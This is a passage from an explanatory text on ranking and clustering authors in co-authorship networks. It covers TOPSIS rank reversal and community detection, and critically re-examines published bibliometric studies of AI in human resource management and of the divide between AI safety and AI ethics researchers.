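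The same can happen with authors. Suppose degree and eigenvector centrality each have three times the weight of closeness and of betweenness. With vector normalisation, A scores 0.56 and E scores 0.48. Then D retires, and the analyst removes D from the list but leaves everyone else's centralities unchanged. A now scores 0.57, but E rises to 0.60 and overtakes A. E now has the highest closeness and betweenness on the list, so its values set the best point for both measures.

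Shih and colleagues conclude that reversals are likely only between options with nearly equal scores, and advise checking gaps below 0.001, but the gap between A and E was 0.08. They analyse what happens under linear normalisation when the best value changes on one criterion, whereas removing D changes the best value on all four. Dividing each column by its highest value would keep A ahead in this case, but the aircraft example shows that linear normalisation doesn't always prevent a reversal.

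Analysts remove people from co-authorship lists for many reasons, such as having too few papers or working outside the country being studied. Each filter could reorder the people who remain. Adding authors to the network is more complicated, because their links can also change other people's centralities.

### Fixing the scale

The usual fix is to set the best and worst points in advance and normalise every score against them, so that an author's score no longer depends on who else is on the list. García-Cascales and Lamata (2012), in *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, proposed changes to Hwang and Yoon's algorithm for this purpose. Costa and colleagues explain that these included adding imaginary best and worst options to keep the two points fixed.

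Some centralities have natural limits that could serve as the ends of the scale. In a network of n people, nobody can have more than n − 1 co-authors, and betweenness as a share of its maximum runs from 0 to 1. But real scores are often far below the upper limit. In Huang and Li's map of evolutionary optimisation, even the top-ranked author had a betweenness of only 0.059, so betweenness would hardly affect the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Costa and colleagues illustrate this problem with a grading system that runs from 0 to 100 when all the actual marks lie between 15 and 40.

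They prefer limits that the user chooses, but the choice affects the result. In their example with ten options, setting the minimum at 20 on every criterion excluded one option and moved another from third place to first. Fixing the limits also doesn't make eigenvector scores independent of the rest of the network, because those scores usually measure authors only relative to one another.

Switching to another decision method may not help either. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) gives an example in which two options have priorities of 0.60 and 0.40. Adding a clearly inferior third option lowers the first to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.50.

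### Averaging ranks and reporting them separately

Averaging each author's ranks is simpler than TOPSIS. If tied authors each get the average of their places, the mean ranks in the small network are 1 for D, 3.1 for E, 3.9 for each of A, B and C, and 6.1 for each of F and G. Because only the order matters, an author with 3,000 co-authors cannot distort the ranking, but a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. A plain average still involves weights, because it weights every measure equally. Shvydun's catalogue of centralities includes more elaborate rank-based methods, named after the voting rules of Borda and Copeland.

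Reporting the measures side by side avoids all these choices. A reader can see that, of the seven authors, D leads on every measure and F and G never rank above anyone, while second place depends on what the list is for.

An analyst who needs a single ranking can show how stable it is by repeating the calculation with other weights and normalisations, and with individual measures or authors left out. In this network, D always ranks first, while E ranges from second to fifth. The analyst can publish that range in little space to warn readers against relying on E's exact rank.

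### Tests on simulated epidemics

Researchers usually test TOPSIS rankings of nodes by simulating an epidemic. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, a few chosen nodes start out infected and may infect their neighbours before they recover. A ranking is better if its top nodes infect more of the network. Hu and colleagues report that their calculated weights gave a more accurate ranking of spreading ability than equal weights did on four real networks.

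Jalayer and colleagues compared TOPSIS with each of the four measures they put into it. Two of their nine networks came from research collaboration. These are the mean percentages of each network infected, averaged over different numbers of starting nodes and different infection strengths:

| Starting nodes chosen by | High-energy theory | Computational geometry |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 18.32 | 22.25 |
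| Betweenness | 17.90 | 22.32 |
| TOPSIS | 17.80 | 22.09 |
| Degree | 17.57 | 21.77 |
| Closeness | 17.09 | 21.40 |
| TOPSIS within communities | 19.37 | 24.32 |

The differences among the first five rows are small, but on all nine networks TOPSIS beat degree and closeness and lost to PageRank and betweenness. Combining the measures protected against choosing the worst one, but PageRank alone would have done better. Jalayer and colleagues' own method, in the last row, divides the network into communities and then applies TOPSIS inside each. It probably does well because its starting nodes are spread out and don't all infect the same people. That helps in choosing a team to spread a message, which is a different task from ranking individuals.

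Other combined methods also disagree with one another. Cao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Important node identification for complex networks based on improved Electre Multi-Attribute fusion*, combine a local and a global measure with ELECTRE, which compares nodes in pairs. On a network of 12 nodes, the eight methods they compare put four different nodes first, and even the three that combine several measures don't agree on the top node. For each real network, they use simulation to find the best weights. These weights suit the spread of an epidemic, and there is no particular reason to expect them to suit a ranking of scholars.

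Simulated spreading is weak evidence of scholarly influence. The infection travels along the same links that produced the centrality scores, so a well-connected author will tend to infect many others regardless of what that author has contributed to the field. The model also can't represent someone reading a stranger's paper, or reading a colleague's and rejecting it. False links are an even greater problem, because the test would count them as support for the ranking. If a database merges two people called Wang Wei, the combined record gains co-authors, so it both ranks higher and infects more of the simulated network.

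## A published ranking examined: AI in human resource management

Human resource management is the work of recruiting, training, assessing and keeping an organisation's staff. To find out who leads research on using AI in this work, Maghsoudi and colleagues built a co-authorship network and ranked its authors with TOPSIS. They posted the study in 2023 and revised it in 2024 with a larger corpus. Together, the two versions contain enough tables to check most of the steps.

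### The study and its results

The corpus came from a keyword search of Web of Science. The first version lists the search terms as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "data mining", "human resource" and "human resource management". Maghsoudi and colleagues used Gephi, a free program for drawing and measuring networks, to map authors, countries, institutions and keywords. Gephi also calculated degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and sorted the nodes into communities.

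| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 20,061 | 32,103 |
| Authors | 43,789 | 102,296 |
| Links | 81,891 | 287,799 |
| Mean co-authors per author | 3.74 | 5.63 |

The revised author network has 14,211 components and a clustering coefficient of 0.956, probably because most components are the author list of a single paper, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The network averages only 2.3 papers per component, and if the largest component held half of the papers, the others would average 1.1 each.

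Gephi's usual clustering figure also gives such authors a lot of weight. It calculates the share of each author's co-author pairs who are linked, then averages those shares over all authors. In the nine-author network, this gives 0.83 for the seven authors with at least two co-authors, compared with 0.75 under the earlier formula. A value of 0.956 is therefore poor evidence of a close-knit field.

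Witold Pedrycz, C. L. Philip Chen and Wei Wang top the combined ranking in both versions. Maghsoudi and colleagues conclude that these three "are driving much of the innovative work bridging AI and HRM", and they advise managers to seek partnerships with leading researchers in the network. They also find three communities among 127 countries, five main ones among 4,036 institutions, and four among the keywords. They think shared regional challenges help explain which countries work together.

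They admit that Web of Science may miss reports, non-English work and the newest papers, and that centrality scores can't show how deep a partnership goes. Most of these limits concern work missing from the corpus, but the study's tables suggest a bigger problem with the papers the search included.

### A search that found control engineering

These are the four keyword communities, with the names from the revised version and the leading keywords from the first:

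| Community | Leading keywords |
|---|---|
| AI for System Identification and Control | neural networks, adaptive control, fuzzy logic, nonlinear system, uncertainty |
| HR Analytics and Performance Management | social network analysis, performance, innovation, sustainability, knowledge management |
| Machine Learning for Classification and Prediction | classification, ensemble learning, extreme learning machines, genetic algorithms, semi-supervised learning |
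| AI and HR in Decision-Making | machine learning, AI, big data, text mining, prediction |

The 20 keywords do not include recruitment, training, pay or staff turnover. Performance and knowledge management come closest, but both are common in other kinds of management research.

The first community looks like engineering. Adaptive control uses a controller that adjusts its own settings as the machine it runs changes, and a nonlinear system is one whose response isn't proportional to its input, such as a robot arm. Maghsoudi and colleagues associate this community with workforce planning and with performance reviews that adapt to business conditions. They write that its methods could be useful for managing staff, which may be true, but a paper on robot arms is still not about human resources. The revised version also calls this group "the eco-friendly community" at one point, apparently because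 it is green on the map.

The ranked researchers' specialisms suggest the same conclusion. Maghsoudi and colleagues looked up the fields of their top 20 and found cybersecurity, robotics, geotechnical risk, bioinformatics and a lot of data mining. None of the 20 entries lists human resource management, though one lists knowledge management and relationships between firms. Maghsoudi and colleagues inferred that data analysts have turned to human resources in recent years. A simpler explanation is that the search collected many AI papers unrelated to human resources, and that prolific researchers who wrote those papers took the top places.

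The search terms don't explain how this happened. A search for any one of the terms should have returned far more than 20,061 papers, because machine learning alone accounts for hundreds of thousands. A search that required a human resources term should have returned little about nonlinear systems. Some other setting or filter probably shaped the corpus.

The first corpus was also about 90% journal articles, with only 1,737 conference papers. That favours parts of AI where researchers publish mainly in journals, including fuzzy logic and control engineering.

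### The closeness leaders

The study lists the top 20 authors on each centrality measure. The degree and betweenness lists share 11 names. The closeness list shares no names with the other three, and none of its 20 authors appears on the final TOPSIS list.

The most likely explanation is that the leaders, like H and I in the nine-author network, have perfect scores inside tiny components. The study doesn't give the size of those components, so this is an inference. If it is right, thousands of authors tie at the maximum, and the order in which the software listed them decided who came first.

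The known details of the calculation are consistent with this. The study's formula divides N − 1 by the sum of an author's distances, with no rule for people the author can't reach. In *Closeness centrality improvements*, an entry on Gephi's bug tracker, a user points out that Gephi calculates a normalised variant of closeness, and that closeness has too many competing definitions for disconnected networks. The user also asks for the number of reachable nodes so that people can normalise the results themselves.

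The entry doesn't give Gephi's formula. According to *Closeness Centrality*, an online tutorial, the most common solution is to average distances over reachable nodes only, the rule that gave H and I their perfect 1. Small groups would also come out on top if the software instead kept N as the size of the whole network but left unreachable people out of the sum. Two people with one joint paper and no other co-authors would then score 102,295.

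The first version of the study says that the author with the highest closeness "has the greatest influence over the entire network", and that others will soon take up a new topic this author introduces. But if this author belongs to a tiny component, no chain of co-authors connects them to the rest of the network.

The error probably had little effect on the final ranking. Suppose half of the 102,296 authors have a closeness of 1. TOPSIS divides each score by the square root of the column's sum of squares. For closeness, that root would be at least 226, so the best and worst authors would differ by at most 0.0044 after the division. A leading author's betweenness could easily exceed 0.1 after the same step, because a few people have most of the total betweenness. Closeness would therefore barely affect the ranking unless it had a very large weight.

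### A combined list that follows betweenness

Maghsoudi and colleagues include a weight for each measure in their TOPSIS formula but don't report the values. Their list of 20 authors also gives ranks without scores, so a reader can't tell whether first place is far ahead of second or barely ahead. The ranks still offer a clue to what drove the result. This is the top ten, with each author's place on two of the separate measures:

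| TOPSIS rank | Degree rank | Betweenness rank | Institution listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedrycz, Witold | 1 | 1 | University of Alberta |
| 2. Chen, C. L. Philip | 2 | 2 | South China University of Technology |
| 3. Wang, Wei | 4 | 3 | UCLA |
| 4. Herrera, Francisco | 3 | 4 | University of Granada |
| 5. He, Wei | 8 | 8 | Purdue University Northwest |
| 6. Liu, Yang | 6 | 7 | Nanyang Technological University |
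| 7. Yang, Jie | below 20 | 6 | Delft University of Technology |
| 8. Yao, Xin | below 20 | 5 | University of Birmingham |
| 9. Shi, Peng | 9 | 13 | University of Adelaide |
| 10. Wang, Zidong | 10 | 11 | Brunel University London |

The top eight researchers on TOPSIS are also the top eight on betweenness, and the first four are in the same order. Luis Martinez ranks 12th on TOPSIS and ninth on betweenness, although he isn't in the top 20 for degree. Enrique Herrera-Viedma is fifth for degree and eighth for eigenvector centrality, but he is outside the top 20 for betweenness and ranks only 19th on TOPSIS.

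Equal weights could easily produce this pattern, since betweenness also dominated the equal-weight example in the small network. Other weights could produce it too, but whichever weights were used, the combined list seems to be largely a ranking by betweenness, the measure that merged names distort most.

Some of the study's comments on the separate measures don't follow from its tables. The first version says that Pedrycz and Chen worked together most often, but it cites a table that ranks authors individually, and two authors can each have many co-authors without ever writing a paper together. It also says that Pedrycz "only had a few connections to the other authors", after reporting that he had the most.

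### Common names and one person's university

The author ranked third is recorded as "Wang, Wei", the same name as the imaginary author in the earlier example. Maghsoudi and colleagues list this author's institution as UCLA and the field as bioinformatics and computational medicine. He, Wei; Liu, Yang; Yang, Jie; Wang, Yu; Wang, Jun; and Wang, Jing are also very common names, and the table lists a single institution and a single set of research interests for each.

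Maghsoudi and colleagues looked up where the top authors worked after the network had scored every paper attached to a name. If several people called Wei Wang share the record, the table credits all their work to the one at UCLA. The record may also belong to a single well-connected Wei Wang, and we can't tell which is right without the underlying papers. The name's third place in both versions doesn't settle the question, because a larger corpus would bring in more papers by every Wei Wang.

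The entry for He, Wei looks doubtful for another reason. It describes a specialist in knowledge management and relationships between firms, but ranks fourth for eigenvector centrality in a network full of control engineers. At least some of the papers may be by a Wei He who has worked at the University of Science and Technology Beijing and is a prolific researcher on adaptive control. Similarly, the table places Wang, Shitong in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while a Shitong Wang known for work on fuzzy systems is at Jiangnan University in China.

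Some authors' records may also be split. The eigenvector list includes "Shi, Peng" at both 9th and 11th, and "Wang, Shitong" at both 10th and 15th. Gephi could have had two nodes for each name, or somebody could have copied a row twice. If the records are split, merging them would raise those authors' scores.

The same errors affect the count of countries. The table of authors lists He, Wei's country as "Indian", and the table of countries lists "Indiana", the American state where Purdue University Northwest is. If the listed institutions are correct, the United States should have three authors instead of two, and the list should cover eight countries instead of nine. Moving the two doubtful entries to China would give China seven authors and the United States one.

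The revised version reports a "notable concentration of influential researchers from China and other Asian countries". Going by the listed institutions, six of the 20 researchers work in Asia (five in China, including Hong Kong, and one in Singapore) and eight in Europe. China may well have a stronger presence than this suggests, but the published table doesn't support the remark.

### Shared challenges and other explanations

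The country map has three communities. The table gives their sizes and the number of links between countries in the same community:

| Leading countries | Countries | Links inside | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, Spain, France, Germany, Italy | 69 | 475 | 0.202 |
| China, United States, Australia, India, Canada | 32 | 160 | 0.323 |
| Malaysia, Pakistan, Egypt, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 26 | 68 | 0.209 |

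These communities are not very separate. The first version reports 1,424 links between countries, so the 703 links within communities are just under half of the total. If the links were distributed at random among all pairs of countries, about 40% would be within communities. Counting joint papers instead of links might show a sharper division, because the two partnerships with the most joint papers, China with the United States and China with Canada, are both within the second community.

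The map doesn't show why the communities formed. Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest that the first group shares an interest in using AI in human resources under European Union rules. But the EU has 27 members, so at least 42 of the 69 countries are outside it. The second group contains China, the United States, Australia, India and Canada, which share no obvious regional challenge. The groups' names also changed between versions. "Emerging Market HR Innovation" seems to have become "HRM in the Middle East and Asia", which describes the leading countries better but changes the account of what unites them.

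Researchers in these countries may also collaborate for other reasons, such as a shared language, study abroad under the same supervisor, or grants that require a foreign partner. One could test the explanation about shared challenges by reading the joint papers. If Malaysia and Pakistan collaborate because of a common problem in managing staff, their joint papers should deal with that problem more often than the papers each country's researchers write without the other.

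The institutional map gives better evidence of regional collaboration. Its 4,036 institutions have 24,655 links, a density of 0.003, while four of the five main communities have densities between 0.013 and 0.019. The table gives 0.023 for the fifth, but the 192 institutions and 643 links it lists imply 0.035. The communities are denser partly because the algorithm is designed to find dense groups. But it used only the links, not the institutions' locations, and the groups it found correspond fairly well to China and its neighbours, the United States and Europe.

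Maghsoudi and colleagues also explain these groups by local employment practices. They discuss Lenovo, Haier and Huawei's adoption of Western management methods for the Chinese group, a shortage of workers for the American group, and the principles of Islamic human resource management for a group centred on Iran, Egypt and Malaysia. How a country's companies manage their staff doesn't explain why its universities write papers together, particularly if many of those papers are about control systems. Proximity and a common funding system are more plausible reasons.

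### Repairing the ranking

The rankings of Pedrycz and Chen are the best supported. They come first and second on degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, they kept those places in the larger corpus, and their names are distinctive. Both are therefore probably very well connected in this collection of AI papers. The collection covers much more than human resources, so their rankings do not show whether either is central to research in that field.

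The corpus needs to be corrected first, since every score depends on it. An analyst could read a random sample of 200 abstracts to estimate, within about seven percentage points, what share of the 32,103 publications concern human resources. If the share is low, the analyst could keep only publications with a human resources term in the title or abstract, read a new sample from those, and rebuild the network from them.

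The next step is to work out which person wrote each paper listed under the 50 highest-ranked names. The analyst could use affiliations, email addresses and ORCID records, and have a person check the doubtful cases. The analyst should do this before calculating any centralities, because separating two people called Wei Wang also changes the shortest paths between other researchers.

Harmonic centrality is a version of closeness that works with unconnected groups, and *Coauthorship networks* (2015) uses essentially the same sum for authors in a psychology journal. *Closeness centrality*, in the documentation for the network program NetworkX, describes a correction by Wasserman and Faust that multiplies an author's closeness by the share of other people the author can reach. With this correction, H's score in the nine-author network falls from 1 to 0.125 and D's from 0.75 to 0.56, so D again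 ranks above H. Scoring only the largest component would be simpler, but with 14,211 components it would leave out at least 14% of the authors.

Dropping closeness may be better still, because it barely separates the leaders even inside one component. *Closeness Centrality* gives the example of actors linked by shared films. Christopher Lee ranks first, at an average of 2.4138 steps from everybody else, and Donald Pleasence ranks second, at 2.4164, so a few missing films could reverse their order.

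The new TOPSIS ranking should include its weights and scores, and the range of ranks each author gets under other reasonable weights. But a corpus limited to human resources may leave little to rank, since it could consist of hundreds of small teams with few links between them, much like the map of lean startup research. In that case, a list of the most relevant papers would be more useful to a manager than a ranking of authors.

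## Communities and bridges: AI safety and AI ethics

Besides ranking individuals, a co-authorship map can help show whether a field is really two fields, and who connects them. Roytburg and Miller used one to study AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly look for technical ways to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, and many worry about future catastrophes. Ethics researchers mostly study harm that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Roytburg and Miller concluded that the divide between safety and ethics is "not merely rhetorical but structural". Checking this conclusion requires knowing how analysts find groups in a network, how they measure the separation between groups, and how much separation chance alone would produce.

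### How software finds communities

Most methods look for the division of a network with the highest modularity. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined this as the share of links inside communities minus the share expected if links ignored the communities:

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²], summed over all communities,

where l is the number of links inside a community, d is the sum of its members' degrees, and L is the number of links in the whole network. Suppose we divide the nine-author network into A to D, E to G, and H and I. Ten of the 11 links are inside communities, a share of 0.91. The expected share is (13/22)² + (7/22)² + (2/22)² = 0.46, so Q is 0.45. Putting all nine authors in one community would raise the share inside to 100%, but the expected share would also be 100%, and Q would be 0.

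Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Random networks can also score high, so a high score doesn't prove that a network has real communities.

A large network has far too many possible divisions to check them all. The popular Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, takes a shortcut:

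1. Every author starts in a community of their own.
2. The program takes one author at a time and moves them to whichever neighbour's community raises Q most, if any does. When D's turn comes, A, B and C are already together. Joining them would raise Q by 3/11 − (9 × 4)/242 = 0.124, and joining E would raise it by only 0.041, so D joins A, B and C.
3. When no single move helps, the program turns each community into one node and starts again on the smaller network.

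The second step can disconnect a community. An author who linked its two halves may move to another community, leaving the halves grouped together with no link between them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, tested for this on several networks, including one of 317,080 authors from DBLP. After one run of Louvain, about 16% of the DBLP communities were badly connected. Running it again from that result raised Q but left about 16% of communities split into parts with no links between them. Their method, Leiden, can split communities before it turns them into nodes, and guarantees that each one is connected.

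Neither method removes a weakness of modularity called the resolution limit. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* illustrates it with 30 groups of five people arranged in a ring. Everyone in a group is linked to everyone else in it, and a single link joins each group to the next. The 30 groups are obvious, but merging them in pairs raises Q from 0.876 to 0.888. In general, maximising modularity can merge two groups joined by a single link if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network. The revised human resource map has 287,799 links, so its threshold is about 379. Two teams of 27 people, each with every possible internal link, could therefore end up as one community because a member of one team wrote a paper with a member of the other. Blondel and colleagues point out that Louvain's earlier rounds often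 keep such groups apart, so an analyst can check those as well as the final result.

Roytburg and Miller labelled authors as safety or ethics researchers based on the words in their papers, rather than using an algorithm to find the groups. They then measured how the two groups connect. Their study can therefore show that the groups are separate, but not that this is the main division in the network. The largest gaps might be between countries or laboratories.

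### Homophily, brokerage and chance

Homophily is the tendency of links to join nodes of the same kind, measured as the share of links that do. If A to D work on safety and E to G work on ethics, then leaving out H and I, nine of the ten links join people in the same field, so homophily is 90%.

Some of that would happen anyway, because two large groups always have many internal links. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with the assortativity coefficient:

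r = (homophily − expected homophily) / (1 − expected homophily).

The coefficient r is 0 when links are independent of the labels and 1 when every link joins two people with the same label. Here the expected homophily is (13/20)² + (7/20)² = 0.545, which gives r = 0.78.

Brokerage means connecting people who would otherwise have no connection. According to *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure*, the sociologist Ronald Burt argued that brokers get more varied information, get it earlier and can control where it goes. The same paper calls betweenness the most established way to measure brokerage. Roytburg and Miller used a variant of betweenness that counts only the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. The small network has 12 such pairs, and D lies on the shortest path in nine of them, or 75%.

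To find out whether a figure like 75% is surprising, an analyst compares it with a null model. In *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, Farine (2017) describes the aim as randomizing the aspect of interest while keeping everything else equal. Roytburg and Miller used two null models.

Label shuffling keeps every link and reassigns the labels at random. Four safety labels and three ethics labels can be assigned to the seven authors in 35 ways. Only the original assignment produces 90% homophily, so the chance of getting it at random is 1 in 35 (about 0.03). Homophily averages 43% across all 35 assignments. D's share of the paths between the groups also averages 43%, well below the actual 75%, so D's brokerage depends heavily on which authors work on safety and which on ethics.

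Degree-preserving rewiring changes who is linked to whom but keeps each researcher's label and number of co-authors (their degree). The program picks two links, such as A–B and F–G, and swaps their ends to make A–G and B–F. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) explains that after many swaps, any remaining difference between the rewired and real networks must come from something other than the degrees.

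This null model suits co-authorship networks poorly. The single swap just described cuts the number of triangles from five to two and clustering from 0.75 to 0.30. A rewired map soon has too few triangles to have plausibly come from a set of multi-author papers. *The role of bipartite structure in R&D collaboration networks* (2019) found that rewiring a network of organisations with joint patents destroyed its clustering completely. A better method, which *Structural Cohesion* (2015) used, randomly reassigns papers to authors while keeping each author's number of papers and each paper's number of authors fixed.

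### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues. Nine of the venues were general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The other three were AIES and FAccT, which specialise in ethics, and SaTML, which specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning.

The study used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, based on surveys of the two fields and reviewed by a graduate researcher from each field. It kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one keyword. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Some of the safety false positives may come from general keywords such as "testing" and "validation".

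Because of these errors, Roytburg and Miller added a second filter, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check from each paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. The study reports this last figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 0.925 is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Kappa would be lower because it corrects for agreement expected by chance, though the agreement is still good.

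The second filter removed irrelevant papers, but the safety and ethics labels still came from the keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Authors get labels the same way, based on all their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
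| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The author network includes only the 4,564 people in the last row. Roytburg and Miller left out the others because including them would make the network too sparse to analyse and make the results depend on how many one-paper authors each field had. That is reasonable, but it means just over half of the people in a study of two separate camps have used the vocabulary of both.

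### The results beside their null models

| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Safety–ethics paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | – |

About 58.0% of the paths between AI safety and AI ethics run through the top 1% of authors, or about 46 people. Roytburg and Miller read this as a sign that a small elite carries the exchange between the fields. But when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, 52.9% of the paths still run through the top 1%. Any two groups scattered over this network would depend heavily on these people, and only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. For the top 5% of authors, the difference is less than two points. Both differences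 are statistically significant but small.

The gap between the observed and rewired figures is larger, which shows that the top authors carry more traffic than their numbers of co-authors alone would explain. This could easily be because researchers work in teams and a few senior people connect the teams, as in most scientific fields.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the fields as extremely fragile. They write that when they removed the authors with the most co-authors, connectivity fell at a rate that "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but their figures show the reverse. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. The share for the top 1% dropped to 0.0% after 100 removals in the real network and both null models,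 most likely because all 46 or so of those people were among the 100 removed.

According to the abstract, 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table that seems to be the source gives 88.1% for the top 5% of *authors*. These claims are quite different, because one author may have connected the fields over a dozen papers.

Distances between authors give only modest support for a divide:

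| Connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. Pairs within a field are still connected more often on average (19.3%) than pairs between fields, mainly because safety researchers are so well connected to one another. At seven steps, 33.8% of pairs between fields are connected, compared with an average of 34.8% within fields, and the difference is not statistically significant.

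Even the comparison with 21.5% may exaggerate the gap. Shuffling the labels should give the average over all pairs of authors included in the shuffle. If only pure safety and pure ethics authors were included, the result would be about 18.6%, the average of the three five-step figures. The actual result is higher, which suggests that mixed authors were included too. If so, some of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% exists because mixed authors are better connected than specialists, rather than because safety and ethics are far apart.

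### What the 83.1% counts

The study's main result is 83.1% homophily in the author network. Roytburg and Miller say this means that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right if half of the authors work on both and their collaborations are included in the count.

Two other figures help show what the study counted: 73.5% of links involving a safety researcher join two safety researchers, and 68.2% of links involving an ethics researcher join two ethics researchers. These figures fit the 83.1% if every link is one of three types: about 47% safety–safety, 36% ethics–ethics and 17% safety–ethics. The same arithmetic fits every other row of the study's homophily table, with no links left over for a mixed category.

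A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Every safety–ethics link must therefore involve at least one mixed author. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to whichever side their keywords favoured. If so, many of the links counted as "within safety" may involve people who have also written about ethics.

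The measure is also circular, because the paper that links co-authors also helps determine their labels. Co-authors therefore tend to have the same label automatically. Suppose a coin toss decided whether P1 and P4 were about safety or ethics, and every author took the label of their paper with the most authors. A to D would always match one another, and so would E to G, so homophily would be 90% or 100% every time. Shuffling authors' labels doesn't account for this, because it breaks up the teams' shared labels. An analyst should instead shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. Farine similarly recommends that researchers studying animals shuffle the original observations rather than the finished network.

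The paper network in the same study mostly avoids this problem. Its nodes are papers, and a link joins two papers that share an author. Nothing forces an author's second paper to have the same label as the first. Homophily is lower there, at 71.2%, and for safety papers fewer than half of the links (46.5%) lead to other safety papers. Estimating the expected homophily from the published percentages allows a fairer comparison:

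| Network | Homophily | Expected | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 83.1% | 51% | 0.66 |
| Papers | 71.2% | 52% | 0.40 |

Newman calculated an r of 0.59 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference. This corpus's r of 0.40 is lower but still well above zero, so its researchers tend to specialise. The author labels also suggest this. 49% of authors with two or more papers are pure, whereas two papers picked at random would be pure papers of the same kind only 41% of the time, and three papers only 19%.

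Roytburg and Miller argue instead that the gap between the two networks arises because a few authors who write for both fields make the literature look more integrated than the people are. This is plausible, since one prolific author can link many papers. The circularity would also produce a gap in the same direction, and measuring how much each contributes would require a new calculation.

Errors in the labels could hide part of the divide or exaggerate it. The safety list includes "interpretability" and "explainability", while the ethics list includes "transparency". A researcher who studies how to explain a rejected loan application could be labelled as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on the wording of an abstract. Random mistakes would make the fields look less separate than they are. But if a group of ethics researchers consistently writes "explainability", the method counts them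 as safety researchers who work mainly with one another. A single average can also hide differences within the network. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) gives five networks with an overall assortativity of 0 but very different internal patterns.

### The case for a real divide

Roytburg and Miller have good reasons to expect a divide, whatever its exact size. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to existential risk takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. People who disagree about this may well avoid working together, and the two fields also have different conferences and sources of funding.

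Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their study leaves out journals, company reports and preprints, and that the 2025 proceedings of two major conferences were not yet available. They accept that defining the fields differently could change the numbers, and that their results may not apply to newcomers. They also write that they measured social and institutional separation, which doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas. Their proposals, such as joint conference tracks and tests that measure both fairness and resistance to misuse, could be worthwhile even if the divide is smaller than 83.1% suggests.

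### Reading the papers instead

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what 3,555 papers are about instead of who co-wrote them. The 1,775 papers on ethics are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. The 1,780 on safety come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, and include preprints that Roytburg and Miller excluded.

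A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the other for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores below 3 count as low, which gives four categories:

| Category | Discusses the other field | Combines the fields | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
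| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The 95.4% and 83.1% figures measure different things, so the higher one isn't necessarily worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, which the scores can't detect. A paper about making an image classifier robust to noise gets low scores simply because it is about image classifiers. Most papers in any field contain little about a neighbouring field, and the study doesn't include another pair of fields, such as robotics and computer vision, to show whether 95.4% is unusually high.

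The scores are also fairly uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate for the first score (a kappa of 0.48) and lower for the second (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not independent checks. This uncertainty matters more for the small categories than for the 95.4%, because reclassifying 20 papers would greatly change a category of 59.

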